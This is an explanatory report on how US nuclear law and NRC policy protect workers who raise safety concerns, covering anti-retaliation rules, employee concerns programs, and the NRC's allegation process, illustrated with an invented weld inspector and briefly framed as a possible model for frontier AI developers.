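# Employee Concerns Programs and Safety-Conscious Work Environment Rules in the US Nuclear Industry, and Their Use as a Model for Frontier AI Developers

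## What do US rules require of nuclear employers when workers raise safety concerns?

An employee concerns program is a company channel, outside the normal management chain, that takes workers' safety concerns and investigates them. Many US nuclear companies run one. Workers can also raise concerns with their supervisors, through routine systems for logging faults, or directly with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants and materials. The NRC's commissioners ("the Commission") set policy and its staff carries it out. A company that holds an NRC licence is called a licensee and bears the primary responsibility for safety at its site.

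Channels for raising safety concerns exist because a technician may know about a bad weld long before any inspector does, and she won't report it if she expects to lose her job for doing so. The NRC wants every licensee to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment." Its policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) defines this as a workplace where employees "feel free to raise concerns" to their own management and to the NRC, without fear of retaliation.

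Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar problem, and the whistleblower laws that cover them are recent. Whether the nuclear arrangements could serve as a model for these companies depends partly on what the arrangements require, which is less than their names suggest. Federal law forbids nuclear employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns, but it does not generally require them to have an employee concerns program.

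### The ban on retaliation

Congress wrote the central prohibition, section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, in 1978 and strengthened it in 1992 and 2005. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection* section, bars employers from firing workers, or discriminating against them over pay or conditions, for what nuclear regulation calls protected activity. This includes telling the employer about an alleged violation of the nuclear safety statutes, refusing to take part in an illegal practice after pointing out the illegality to the employer, testifying before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding, and starting or assisting a proceeding to enforce the law.

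The employee protection section of the Energy Reorganization Act did not originally mention concerns raised only with an employer. It covered employees who had testified, given evidence or brought suit, according to a Senate committee report reproduced in the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act*. This left it unclear whether the law protected a worker who had only told her boss. The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* summarises a June 1986 letter to Duke Power about an alleged case of discrimination, in which the agency said that internal reports were protected even if the worker had never contacted the NRC. A licensee had disputed this, and Congress resolved the question in 1992 by adding internal reports to the statute. Any in-house channel depends on that amendment, because if the law protected only workers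 who went to the government, a program that invited them to speak up internally would expose them to retaliation.

"Employer" here means licensees, licence applicants, and their contractors and subcontractors. It also includes many Department of Energy contractors and, since 2005, the department itself and the NRC. The protections do not cover a worker who deliberately causes a violation without the employer's direction.

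A worker who believes their employer has retaliated has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, up from 30 days before 1992. The Labor Department then has 30 days to investigate and 90 days, counted from the complaint, to issue an order. If it finds a violation, it must order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay, and it may add compensatory damages. If the worker asks, it must also order the employer to pay the worker's legal costs. Since 2005, a worker who has waited a year without a final decision, and has not caused the delay in bad faith, can bring the case anew in federal district court.

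The rules on proof favor the worker. Suppose a plant lays off a technician three months after she reported a faulty valve. She has to show that her report contributed to the layoff, even if it wasn't the main reason. If she does, the employer loses unless it can show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have laid her off anyway. Both tests also apply before an investigation begins. The Labor Department must dismiss a complaint that makes no initial showing of a link between the report and the layoff, and it does not investigate if the employer can already meet its own burden.

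Congress also barred the NRC from delaying action on an alleged substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the NRC may not consider that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists.

Section 211 compensates the worker, while the NRC's own regulation for reactors, 10 CFR 50.7, punishes the employer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011), if a licensee, an applicant or one of their contractors retaliates, the NRC may impose a civil penalty or deny, suspend or revoke the licence. The list of protected acts closely follows the statute's and expressly adds giving information to the NRC and asking it to act against the employer. Managers are also exposed, since the NRC warned in 1996 that it may take civil and criminal action against the person responsible for the retaliation. The NRC does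 not get workers their jobs back, so a worker seeking reinstatement must go to the Labor Department.

Paragraph (f) of the same regulation bars employment agreements from including any provision that would prohibit, restrict or otherwise discourage protected activity, such as taking information to the NRC. This includes agreements that settle a worker's retaliation complaint, where an employer has the most reason to want such a provision. An employer that violates the rule faces the same sanctions as one that fires a whistleblower.

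Paragraph (d) of 50.7 allows employers to discipline or dismiss a worker who has raised concerns, as long as they do so for legitimate reasons. Employers must also post a notice of workers' rights where people will pass it on the way to work. In the 1980s, after a series of complaints to the Labor Department, the NRC suggested that some had arisen because not all employers knew what 50.7 required.

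The NRC has put the same prohibition into a dozen parts of its regulations, so it also covers companies without reactors. As of July 2026, the *Employee protection* text in Part 70 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to licensees that handle certain nuclear materials, began with the same words as the reactor rule. Power Magazine reported that on July 1, 2026 the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures affecting Part 50, which contains the reactor rule, and seven other parts. The proposal followed an executive order that called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The NRC cannot amend Section 211 through rulemaking because it is a statute.

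### What the NRC expects but does not require

The rules above concern acts against individual workers. But a single dismissal that colleagues see as retaliation may be enough to stop the rest from speaking up. The 1996 policy statement addresses this wider problem, though its legal force is much weaker than that of the rules above. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), also known as Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-18, states that licensees and contractors are "expected, although not required by regulation" to establish and maintain such an environment.

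No general rule requires nuclear employers to have an employee concerns program. In 1996 the NRC encouraged licensees to offer workers some alternative to raising concerns with their supervisor, and gave four examples that companies had used: an open door to higher managers, a route to the quality assurance group, an ombudsman, or "some form of an employee concerns program". It stated more than once that it was not requiring any of them. It said a licensee should judge its own need by the number of its employees, the complexity and hazards of its work, and the history of allegations against it. The NRC can still order a particular company to have a program, as it did at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in 1996, but that is an exceptional measure for a site already in trouble.

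The NRC may take enforcement action if a licensee has failed to establish a safety-conscious environment, "as evidenced by retaliation against an individual". But the binding rules already prohibit that retaliation, and the policy statement creates no separate penalty for a plant where workers are afraid to raise concerns but no one has been retaliated against.

The Commission also expects workers normally to raise a concern with their employer before or when they bring it to the NRC. It described the NRC as a "safety valve" and not a substitute for raising concerns with the employer. Workers may still come to the agency at any time, and an employer that punishes a worker for not going to the company first can expect close scrutiny.

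### How the expectation stayed an expectation

The NRC set up a review team in 1993 after questions about how well it dealt with retaliation. The team's January 1994 report, NUREG-1499, recommended, among many other things, that the agency issue a policy statement on the working environment. The Commission published a draft in February 1995. Some commenters feared that it would steer workers away from the NRC, since it told them to go to their employers as well. Some thought the agency needed no policy if it used its existing powers against employers who retaliate. Others found the passages on employee concerns programs too prescriptive, or doubted that such programs did much for safety culture. In the final version, the NRC dropped a sentence that had worried the first group, about employees' duty to inform their employer, and stressed that alternative programs were optional.

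Nine months later, the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment* (1997) sought comment on a far stronger, standardised approach that would *require* licensees to maintain such an environment, with clearly defined attributes. The agency would monitor a set of indicators that together might reveal a worsening trend, and it would have a list of remedies to impose on a licensee that failed to meet the requirement. NRC (1997) staff later said the draft wording could have gone into a regulation, a new policy statement or the agency's enforcement policy.

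The industry opposed the proposal, and lawyers for four utilities called one of its options "an expansive, unprecedented rule" in Commonwealth Edison's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* comments. According to the NRC, virtually everyone who commented agreed that a standard approach was unwarranted and that the agency should judge case by case. All the commissioners voted to withdraw the proposal. The staff had hoped to keep looking for usable indicators, but the NRC's *Voting Summary* records that Commissioner Diaz opposed even that because he thought urgent licensing work was a better use of the agency's resources. The *Staff Requirements Memorandum* (Hoyle, 1998) conveyed the decision in January 1998, and the NRC (1998) published the withdrawal on February 6.

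The Commission's reason was that the 1996 statement had made its expectations clear and that it already had enough regulatory tools for licensees that fell short. This is only partly convincing, because penalties come after an employer has retaliated and special orders come after serious problems at a plant. The proposed indicators were meant to give earlier warning, and existing powers did not replace them. In 2005 the NRC also wrote that it continued to note weakness in the work environment "at all types of facilities" it regulated.

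By then the NRC had again considered whether to write a rule. A petitioner asked in 1999 for a rule on training managers in this area, and the NRC denied the petition in April 2004. A staff task group formed in 2000 reviewed the agency's employee protection standards and reported in September 2002. On March 26, 2003, the Commission responded by directing the staff to write guidance on "best practices" instead of a new rule.

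Industry representatives objected even to guidance and thought that they should write it themselves, the NRC (2004) reported. The Commission considered the objection and in August 2004 told the staff to go ahead. Dugger (2004), in *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment*, then restated the industry's objections on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its policy organisation. He argued that reactor operators already knew everything in the draft. The small licensees who might learn from it could not afford to follow it, he said, while the large ones would spend heavily just to avoid any suggestion of neglect. He also expected inspectors to treat the document as a standard even if it was labelled guidance, and he objected to details such as a senior management review of every disciplinary action above an oral reprimand.

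Dugger's most interesting argument came from Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, who warned in 2002 that regulating safety culture could create a "paradox" in which companies meet only the regulator's minimum and stop trying to do better on their own. That could well happen, but Dugger's letter gave no example of it, and the concern is weaker at a plant whose managers were not trying very hard to begin with.

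The NRC staff replied that the industry's handbook dealt mainly with power plants and employee concerns programs, whereas the new guidance would serve any licensee or contractor and any process for resolving problems. No other document brought the material together. One commenter, unlike the industry, wanted a document that all plants must follow, and the staff answered that no NRC guidance imposes requirements. The staff conceded most other points. It reworded "should" statements as suggestions, stopped specifying which level of management ought to review disciplinary actions, and agreed to tell inspectors not to use the document when they assess a licensee. However, it maintained that a company that reviews disciplinary actions only after somebody alleges retaliation has already missed its chance to prevent it.

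The NRC published the guidance in August 2005 despite the industry's objections. It mostly accepted the industry's view of what status the guidance should have, and presented it as a sample of practices that had worked in some places.

In it, the NRC also distinguished "safety culture" from "safety-conscious work environment", terms that people in the industry often used interchangeably. Safety culture, which the Commission had described in 1989 as "the necessary full attention to safety matters", is the broader term, and workers' willingness to raise concerns is one attribute of it. The Commission kept this distinction in its 2011 Safety Culture Policy Statement. *Defining a safety conscious work environment*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, notes that the statement includes an environment for raising concerns among the traits of a positive safety culture. Because this too is a policy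 statement, a licensee that falls short of it breaks no regulation unless it has also done something like punish a worker for speaking up.

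## How does an employee concerns program handle a concern?

An employee concerns program handles concerns that workers don't want to raise with their supervisor or enter in the corrective action program, the plant's routine system for logging, ranking and fixing problems. Workers may also use it after trying both without success. The NRC (2004) cited the January 2002 edition of the industry's guide to these programs, the Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 97-05. NRC staff reviewed that edition and a draft of the next, and agreed that both contained elements important to a safety-conscious work environment. The NRC's 2005 guidance covers these programs as well as training, surveys, contractors and discipline. Neither the guide nor the NRC guidance is binding, so programs differ from site to site.

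An invented example shows how the channels connect. Dana, a weld inspector, works for a contractor at a reactor shut down for refuelling. She finds a record stating that a colleague examined a weld on a backup cooling pipe on a certain day, but she remembers that nobody had yet put up the scaffolding needed to reach it.

### Before the program

Dana's supervisor is the quickest route because he can walk over to the pipe and look. *TVA ECP booklet* (Shuttleworth, 2019), an email between NRC staff, includes a handbook on how supervisors should handle a worker's concern. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, wrote the handbook for its non-nuclear units. Supervisors should first find out whether anyone is in immediate danger, then ask what the concern is, what will happen if nobody deals with it, whether the worker is afraid of the consequences of speaking out,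 and whether she wants to stay confidential or anonymous. Within 30 days, they should investigate, tell her the result and ask whether it satisfies her. If it doesn't, they should encourage her to go further up the chain of command or to the employee concerns program.

Workers don't have to follow this order. The Department of Energy's sites run programs much like those at NRC-licensed plants, and UCOR, one of the department's cleanup contractors, encourages employees to try their supervisor first but does not require it.

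Dana's foreman tells her that the date is probably a clerical error and that the shutdown is already behind schedule, so she files a report in the corrective action program. Most technical faults belong there because the program tracks each one until somebody resolves it. For serious problems, the NRC recommends that the plant look for the root cause and the "extent of the condition", meaning whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Here, that would mean checking other records the same inspector signed.

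But the people who evaluate her report may work in the department that made the mistake, and may know she filed it. Suppose they close it after confirming only that the form is complete, and her foreman starts leaving her off the shift list. She now has an unanswered technical concern and a possible case of retaliation, so she has good reason to go to the employee concerns program.

### Inside the program

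Programs take concerns by phone, through drop boxes or in person. The NRC advises that workers should be able to find the program's office easily, but warns that an overly visible office may prevent discreet visits.

Intake staff should not demand proof. BHI Energy, a nuclear contractor with its own program, accepts concerns "valid or not". One commenter wanted the NRC's guidance to state that workers should explain the basis for a concern, but NRC staff refused because people who couldn't might not raise one.

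A program must also decide which subjects it accepts. The NRC's review team worried that some programs took only concerns that were "safety-related" in a narrow regulatory sense (Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues, 1994, *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation*). A worker with doubts about site security or radiation practices might then stay away. *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law firm's commentary on an NRC order to the operator Southern Nuclear, quotes an argument that a wider scope at a construction site builds trust, and that some issues that don't look like nuclear safety concerns turn into them. A wider scope also means a heavier caseload, with more ordinary workplace disputes. Duke Energy directs its nuclear workers to human resources for concerns unrelated to safety.

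Dana can give her name openly, give it in confidence, or stay anonymous. She chooses to give it in confidence. Anonymity would make her harder to single out, but the investigator might be unable to ask her when the scaffolding went up. It could also weaken a later retaliation claim, which would depend partly on whether her employer knew she had raised a concern.

**Screening.** Program staff must share a concern's technical details with the plant's engineers while the investigation is under way. Under the NRC's guidance, these concerns need the same two reviews as those in the corrective action program: an operability review, to determine whether the equipment can still do its job, and a reportability review, to determine whether the plant must notify the NRC. Dana's program manager therefore sends the weld's details, without her name, to the engineers who can judge whether the pipe is fit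 for use. This is the main link between the two programs, and without it a dangerous fault reported in confidence could fail to reach the people who can assess it.

**Choosing an investigator.** The program can investigate a concern itself or refer it to people with the right expertise. A National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) procedure requires the organisation that receives a referral to report its results and recommendations to the program manager within a set period. Referral brings in knowledge that the program's staff may lack, but it can also return the concern to the managers it is about. Commenters complained to Lieberman and colleagues that some programs received concerns independently but then automatically passed them to line management. In Dana's case, a welding engineer from outside her contractor could examine the record while someone else looks into her missing shifts.

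**Protecting a worker's identity.** Removing a worker's name may not be enough. If only three people inspected the welds on a pipe, asking about one of those weld records points to her. The investigator could request 20 weld records instead of one, which takes more work, but she may still be easy to identify. Lieberman and colleagues reported that good programs told workers about this risk.

After an investigation, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Employees Concern Program Manual* (2019) classifies a concern as "substantiated" if the evidence corroborates it and "unsubstantiated" if the investigator could not corroborate it. An "unsubstantiated" finding does not mean that the worker was shown to be wrong. For example, the investigator might establish that the scaffolding went up a day after the recorded inspection but be unable to tell whether the inspector lied or wrote down the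 wrong date.

Investigators disagree about whether they should also conclude that someone broke the law. The National Association of Employee Concerns Professionals' *Should ECP Investigations Reach Legal Conclusions* (2016) describes a conference debate between investigators who drew such conclusions and others who avoided them. A finding of illegal retaliation would give Dana a clearer answer, but would be awkward for the company if it later had to defend itself in court.

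The program usually cannot order a repair. In the Department of Energy's *Employee Concerns Program Process Flow Chart* (2021), the investigator writes a report with conclusions and recommendations, the program advises management, and the case closes. A manager with authority over the work must agree before anyone re-examines Dana's weld.

**Feedback and appeal.** The NRC recommends that programs keep workers informed, including those who want to stay anonymous, though privacy may limit what a program can disclose. Many programs once did this badly. Some of the people who wrote to Lieberman and colleagues had received an impersonal computer printout as their answer, and fewer than a quarter of power plants circulated the outcome of anonymous concerns. If Dana thinks the investigator missed the point, Dana could appeal through mediation or a formal process for differing professional opinions.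 The NRC suggests offering an appeal but does not specify who should decide it.

### What senior managers learn from it

The NRC also suggests that programs regularly send senior managers an analysis of their cases. Useful figures include the age of unresolved concerns, the share that arrive anonymously, and the number workers raise internally compared with the number they take to the NRC. None of these is reliable alone. A plant with few concerns might have few problems, or its workers might be too frightened to report them.

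Surveys can help to tell these apart. The NRC advises having people independent of the surveyed group run them, letting workers take part during working hours, and telling the workforce what the survey found. An industry commenter objected to an earlier draft that had managers "promise to share" the results, and the final version is less strict. Interviews with departing employees may bring out concerns they did not feel able to raise earlier.

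The NRC also recommends training managers to notice when schedule pressure is making them less receptive and recognise signs that workers are afraid. In its 2004 draft, the NRC called for refresher training at least once a year and suggested site-wide bonuses that put safety objectives ahead of production goals. In the final guidance, it recommends "periodic" training and mentions only recognition for people who raise concerns. Recognition needs care because a public award to Dana would reveal to her foreman that she had reported the weld.

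### Reviewing discipline before it happens

A program that finds the bad weld has still failed Dana if her employer then dismisses her for reporting it. The NRC therefore suggests that management review proposed dismissals and other penalties before they take effect. Reviewers ask four questions:

- Has the worker raised a concern or engaged in other protected activity?
- Is the proposed action adverse to her?
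- Does the company know about the protected activity?
- Is there evidence that it is the reason for the action?

They also check whether the penalty is consistent with past practice and her earlier appraisals, and whether her supervisor seems to be rushing unnecessarily.

TVA's *Adverse Employment Action* (2011) turned this into a procedure for its nuclear sites. The manager who proposes the penalty fills in a form. Employee relations staff then independently check whether the worker has filed problem reports or used the employee concerns program. If she has, a vice president or a delegate must review the case before the manager acts, and may object, state no objection, or send it back with questions. If the penalty could look like retaliation or frighten colleagues, the vice president asks for a different penalty, a plan to limit the damage, or both. The guideline is five working days from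 the end of screening to a decision. Managers may remove a worker immediately if there is doubt about the worker's ability to work safely, but the review must follow within five working days.

To check whether Dana needs protection, employee relations staff ask the program's manager about her, so more people learn that she used a confidential channel. If she had raised her concern anonymously, the check would have missed her.

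Suppose Dana's employer now puts her on a layoff list. TVA's procedure also covers suspensions and terminations of contract workers, but the contractor still makes the final decision and TVA presents its view as advice. Industry commenters had warned the NRC that plants could become legally liable as co-employers if they got involved in contractors' personnel decisions. NRC staff replied that a licensee remains responsible for its contractors' compliance. They also declined to promise that a senior manager's review would protect a company from a later finding of retaliation, because senior managers can themselves cause violations.

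In its 1996 policy statement, the NRC described another option, the "holding period", in which the employer keeps or restores the worker's pay and benefits while it reconsiders the case or the Labor Department investigates. The arrangement is voluntary for both sides. Dana would keep her income during the dispute, and her colleagues would not see her punished before anyone had decided whether the punishment was lawful.

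### Who runs the program

The program's manager might report to the head of the plant or to an executive at headquarters. A plant head can get problems fixed quickly but is also under pressure to finish shutdowns on time. Reporting to headquarters helps protect the program from that pressure, but the executive may know less about the site, and the protection is weak if the pressure comes from headquarters itself. Most of the people who commented to Lieberman and colleagues preferred that the manager report to a high-level corporate official. In the team's 1993 survey, 63 of 72 power plant sites had a program, and about three-quarters of the programs were reportedly independent of line management.

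Internal investigators know the plant and cost less than outside ones, but they may be investigating their friends. At Paragon, a nuclear supplier, the employee concerns committee includes the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the vice presidents for human resources and quality assurance. They have the power to act on concerns, but the vice president for quality assurance also administers the program, so a worker who doubts a quality record would be reporting it to the executive in charge of quality. Outside investigators avoid this conflict, but they cost more, need time to learn the plant and still depend on the company for their next contract. About a third of the independent programs in the 1993 survey used outside consultants at least occasionally.

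Reports to the board would protect against executives who withhold bad news. The NRC's guidance recommends reports to senior management and lets the company decide whether to report to the board as well. But directors may get a summary too general to act on, or one so detailed that it reveals who complained.

Contractors' workers need extra attention because they have little job security and their supervisors are under pressure over cost and schedule. The NRC suggests that a plant tell its contractors either to maintain an effective program of their own or to adopt the plant's. The plant's program lets Dana avoid her employer's managers, but her employer's own program could deal with her shifts directly. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site, the Department of Energy and its contractors share the department's *Hanford Site-Wide Employee Concerns Program Procedure* (2024), which they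 developed together and first issued in 2013.

### Can a company-paid program be independent?

The main objection to these programs is that the company pays the investigators and decides what to do with their findings. Several commenters told Lieberman and colleagues that the programs' only purpose was to tell management who was complaining. Some wanted the NRC to take part in each program directly. Others proposed that each licensee have an "independent safety advocate" licensed by the NRC and answerable to it. Most of the employees who commented had bad experiences with existing programs or a poor opinion of them. People with grievances are more likely to comment, so this doesn't show how common bad programs were, but it does show that some workers thought the programs were dangerous to use.

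Defenders answer that the company has the detailed knowledge and resources to fix the problem, and that most employees would rather settle matters internally. The review team accepted this and recommended that major licensees have some channel outside the normal process. It opposed making employee concerns programs compulsory, arguing that the NRC could not easily ensure independence, credibility or management support through inspection and enforcement. The team thought that even a well-funded program with good procedures could be useless if workers believed management secretly opposed it.

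This is a good argument for having an internal program, but it gives Dana little reason to trust the one at her plant. Reporting to headquarters and hiring outside investigators reduce the conflict of interest without removing it, because the company chooses both. Her better protection is that she can take the weld record to the NRC at any time, even before the company finishes its investigation.

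## What happens when a worker takes a concern to the regulator?

Suppose Dana stops waiting for her plant's program and calls the NRC. She has three complaints: a weld on a backup cooling pipe may never have been inspected, someone may have falsified its record, and her foreman has left her off the shift list since she reported it. The NRC tracks each separately because different people handle them and the rules on protecting her identity differ.

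The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), also called Management Directive 8.8, sets out the procedure agency staff must follow. It defines an allegation as an unverified claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in NRC-regulated activity. Anyone, including members of the public and organisations, may make one anonymously. NRC staff may also identify one in a newspaper or social media post. The agency accepts any claim that fits the definition, even if it does not describe a violation. If workers report that their colleagues are afraid to speak up, the NRC will evaluate that too, although it cannot issue a notice of violation for it.

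The NRC refers complaints about ordinary workplace safety to the licensee and, where appropriate, to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and complaints about misconduct by its own staff to its inspector general. It also excludes problems already in a plant's corrective action program, unless the worker can explain why the plant has handled them badly or will do so. A worker who only repeats her internal report might therefore be turned away. Dana can explain what the plant did wrong, because it closed her report after confirming only that the form was complete.

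### From the first call to the review board

Dana can call the NRC's safety hotline, send an email or letter, or talk to one of the resident inspectors, who are NRC employees working at the plant. If she talks to an inspector, she should make clear that she is unhappy with the plant's response. Plant employees routinely tell inspectors about faults as part of their jobs, and inspectors don't treat these conversations as allegations unless the employee describes wrongdoing or is dissatisfied with how the company dealt with the problem.

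The NRC does not accept information "off the record". If a caller won't give her name, staff should note her number from caller ID, tell her they have it, and ask whether they may use it if they need more information. This could alarm a caller who thought she was anonymous, and staff must report any sign that the practice is harming the program.

Whoever takes Dana's call should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days. The coordinator convenes an allegation review board, made up of a senior manager as chair, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office. The board normally meets within 30 days of the call. Until then, staff generally don't check the claim or mention it to the plant. But if the claim raises an "overriding safety issue", one that may pose an immediate or significant threat to public health, safety or security, the NRC responds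 immediately and normally phones the licensee.

The board judges how much each concern matters for safety, then assigns the work and estimates how long it should take. It can choose an inspection, a technical review, an investigation, a request to the licensee, or some combination of these. The chair makes the final decision. Dana should receive a letter within 30 days of her call that restates her concerns, which gives her a chance to correct any misunderstanding.

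According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, the agency aims to finish within six months unless a case is complex or involves wrongdoing or retaliation. If technical questions are still open at six months, the board should meet again then and about every four months afterwards. The agency should update Dana on her case at least every 180 days. Most of these limits are targets that apply "normally", and the directive gives her no remedy if the agency misses one.

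### Asking the company to investigate itself

The board could send an inspector to look into the weld, or ask the licensee to investigate and report back, which the NRC calls a request for information. NRC staff should make such a request "whenever possible and appropriate". The licensee's employees can get to the pipe, the paperwork and the people involved more quickly than the NRC. The reply also helps the agency see how the company treats its workers' concerns.

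Requests also save inspectors' time, which may soon matter more. In March 2026, CNN's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that NRC officials were proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, though officials said this would not affect resident inspectors. With fewer hours, the agency would have more reason to rely on licensees' answers and less time to check them. One NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

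The main objection to referring a worker's allegation to the licensee is that she often goes to the NRC because she doesn't trust her employer to investigate. After a panel discussion in February 2009, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, recommended that the NRC refer as few allegations as possible. The policy at the time directed the agency to refer "as many allegations as possible to the licensee for action and response". The 2024 directive still favours asking the licensee, but NRC staff must evaluate the reply and reach their own conclusion.

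There are several safeguards. Unless there is an overriding safety issue, staff generally don't send a request if:

- the details would reveal who raised the concern, and she has not accepted that risk;
- the licensee could use the information to undermine an investigation or inspection;
- the allegation is against senior managers or the people who would receive the request;
- the information came from another government agency that objects.

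The board also considers the worker's view and how well the licensee has answered earlier requests. Staff should make all reasonable efforts to tell Dana before they contact the plant, but she generally cannot stop them from doing so. The NRC leaves her name out of the request and does not publish the request. The licensee should explain how it chose qualified and independent reviewers, and how it decided how many people to interview and how many records to sample.

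NRC staff review the reply and should verify parts of it independently. They might do their own inspection, but the directive also allows lighter checks, such as confirming that the documents the licensee cites exist and apply to the case. A light check would be of little use to Dana. If her colleague signed for a weld he never examined, the record exists and looks normal, so the NRC could repeat the plant's original mistake. Asking the licensee makes sense for a leaking valve that its engineers can find and fix, but when the accuracy of the licensee's own records is in doubt, the NRC needs independent evidence, such as a fresh examination of the weld or the dates the scaffolding went up.

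### Investigating deliberate violations

Dana's case should follow a different process because it involves possible falsification. The NRC calls a violation "wrongdoing" if somebody committed it deliberately or with careless disregard for the rules, and its investigators handle these cases. Technical staff should normally consult the investigators before inspecting anything or telling the licensee about the allegation.

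The review board gives each investigation a high, normal or low priority. Investigators spend up to 90 days on a preliminary evaluation and then set an expected completion date, so the whole investigation has no fixed time limit. They may stop early because the alleged conduct, even if it happened, would not break any rule, or because they lack the resources to continue. If they substantiate the claim, they inform the Justice Department, which may prosecute. If the department takes the case, the NRC generally suspends its own enforcement until the department finishes its review.

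### How far the NRC protects a worker's name

The NRC normally refuses to confirm or deny to a licensee that a particular person has made an allegation. Its inspection reports discuss the problem without mentioning a complaint, and staff generally don't use names at review board meetings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, a guide from an advocacy group, states that the inspectors who look into an allegation would not know its source. However, the 2024 directive lets managers give the name to assigned staff who need it to evaluate the concern.

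The NRC may have to disclose Dana's name outside the agency because of an overriding safety issue, a court order or the Freedom of Information Act. It may also disclose her name to inform Congress or another government agency, to support an enforcement hearing, or to pursue an investigation of wrongdoing. She can lose protection of her identity through her own actions, such as going public. If the NRC releases her name, it should tell her.

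When a worker claims retaliation, the NRC tells them that it will disclose their identity if it investigates, because investigators can't ask an employer why it cut a worker's shifts without naming the worker. If the worker insists on confidentiality, the NRC normally doesn't investigate the claim.

A worker who is too frightened to give details under the standard terms can ask to become a "confidential source" under a written agreement. The NRC grants this status sparingly, and never for retaliation claims. Staff may contact a confidential source using plain envelopes and rental cars to hide the NRC's involvement. They can give her name to the licensee only if there is an overriding safety issue and she consents. If she refuses or they can't reach her, the Commission decides whether to disclose it. If a worker turns down confidential source status and still withholds the details, the NRC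 may consider a subpoena.

### Closing the case

When the NRC finishes, it sends Dana a letter with its conclusion on each concern and the reasons for it. If staff relied on the licensee's reply, the letter should describe the reply and how they checked it. Staff may find that her facts were right but there was no safety problem, for example because the recorded date was wrong but somebody examined the weld properly the next day. They can also close a concern because they lack the information to decide. For the most sensitive security concerns, the letter repeats what the worker alleged but gives no details of what the NRC found.

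If Dana thinks the answer is wrong, she can write back. The review board must then meet again, and the agency normally replies within 30 days. The office that closed the case handles this reconsideration, so it is not an independent appeal.

An open allegation does not automatically delay a licence. If it bears on a pending licensing decision, NRC staff must judge whether they can still make the necessary safety findings, considering how likely the allegation is to be true and how much it would matter if true.

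### When the complaint is about retaliation

Dana's lost shifts may be a matter for both the Labor Department, which can order a remedy for her, and the NRC, which can only punish her employer. A complaint to one does not count as a complaint to the other. The NRC may investigate while a Labor Department case is under way, depending on the merits of the case and its importance relative to other investigations (NRC 1996). If the NRC finishes first, it tells both sides what it concluded. If a worker complains only to the Labor Department, the NRC gets a copy of her complaint and evaluates the safety concern behind it.

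Dana must give the NRC facts that suggest retaliation. Those facts must cover the same four points that a plant's management should check before it punishes a worker. She doesn't have to prove any of them yet, but she must make the claim herself, because the NRC does not treat a third party's claim of retaliation as an allegation.

If Dana's account is sufficient, the NRC almost always offers mediation before it starts an investigation. In this process, called early alternative dispute resolution, a neutral mediator helps Dana and her employer reach a settlement. It is voluntary, either side can leave at any time, and the NRC aims for a settlement within 90 days of their agreeing to take part. If Dana declines, the talks fail or the licensee doesn't respond, the case goes to the investigators. If Dana doesn't answer the offer, the board discusses whether to close the case.

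A mediated settlement might restore the worker's job and wages within months, which an NRC investigation can't do. The NRC also argues that resolving disputes quickly is good for the working environment.

But a settlement ends the NRC's involvement in the retaliation claim without an investigation or a penalty. Nobody determines whether the employer broke the law, and Dana's colleagues may never learn that it faced any consequences. An employer that could afford to settle each case might avoid a finding indefinitely. To limit this, NRC lawyers check each agreement for terms that would stop the worker from raising concerns, and the agency can take past settlements into account when several people at the same company report that they fear retaliation. A settlement also doesn't close Dana's technical concern about the weld.

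Dana could also lose her chance to file a claim with the Labor Department, because mediation does not pause the 180-day filing limit. Even if she called the NRC on the day her foreman first cut her shifts, waiting 30 days for the review board and spending 90 days in mediation would use up two-thirds of that time. The NRC must warn her about this in its letter offering mediation.

If the NRC does investigate and find retaliation, the penalty may not survive a challenge. In 2020 the agency cited TVA for four violations of the employee protection rule and imposed a civil penalty. An NRC licensing board ruled for TVA on three of them as a matter of law, and in November 2021 the staff withdrew the whole action instead of appealing the ruling or litigating the fourth, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021).

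The NRC can also act before any retaliation happens. If Dana has good reason to think she is about to lose her job, and lets the agency name her, it can tell senior managers privately, in a meeting, call or letter, that it knows about her fears and will be watching. When several workers at one company have such fears, the NRC can inspect the working environment or issue a public chilling effect letter.

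### What the 2026 reorganisation changed

The NRC announced a major reorganisation on February 4, 2026, partly to comply with Executive Order 14300, which ordered reform of the agency (Nuclear News, *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing*, 2026). The reorganisation began around early July, judging by Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*, published on October 20, 2026.

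Under the plan, the Office of Enforcement, which ran the allegation program, stops being a separate office. According to *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (May 2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the office's enforcement and allegations staff move either to the office for nuclear materials or to the new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, which also oversees the allegation program. The NRC conceded that the change might reduce the efficiency gained from a central office, but expected licensing, inspection and enforcement staff to work together more closely.

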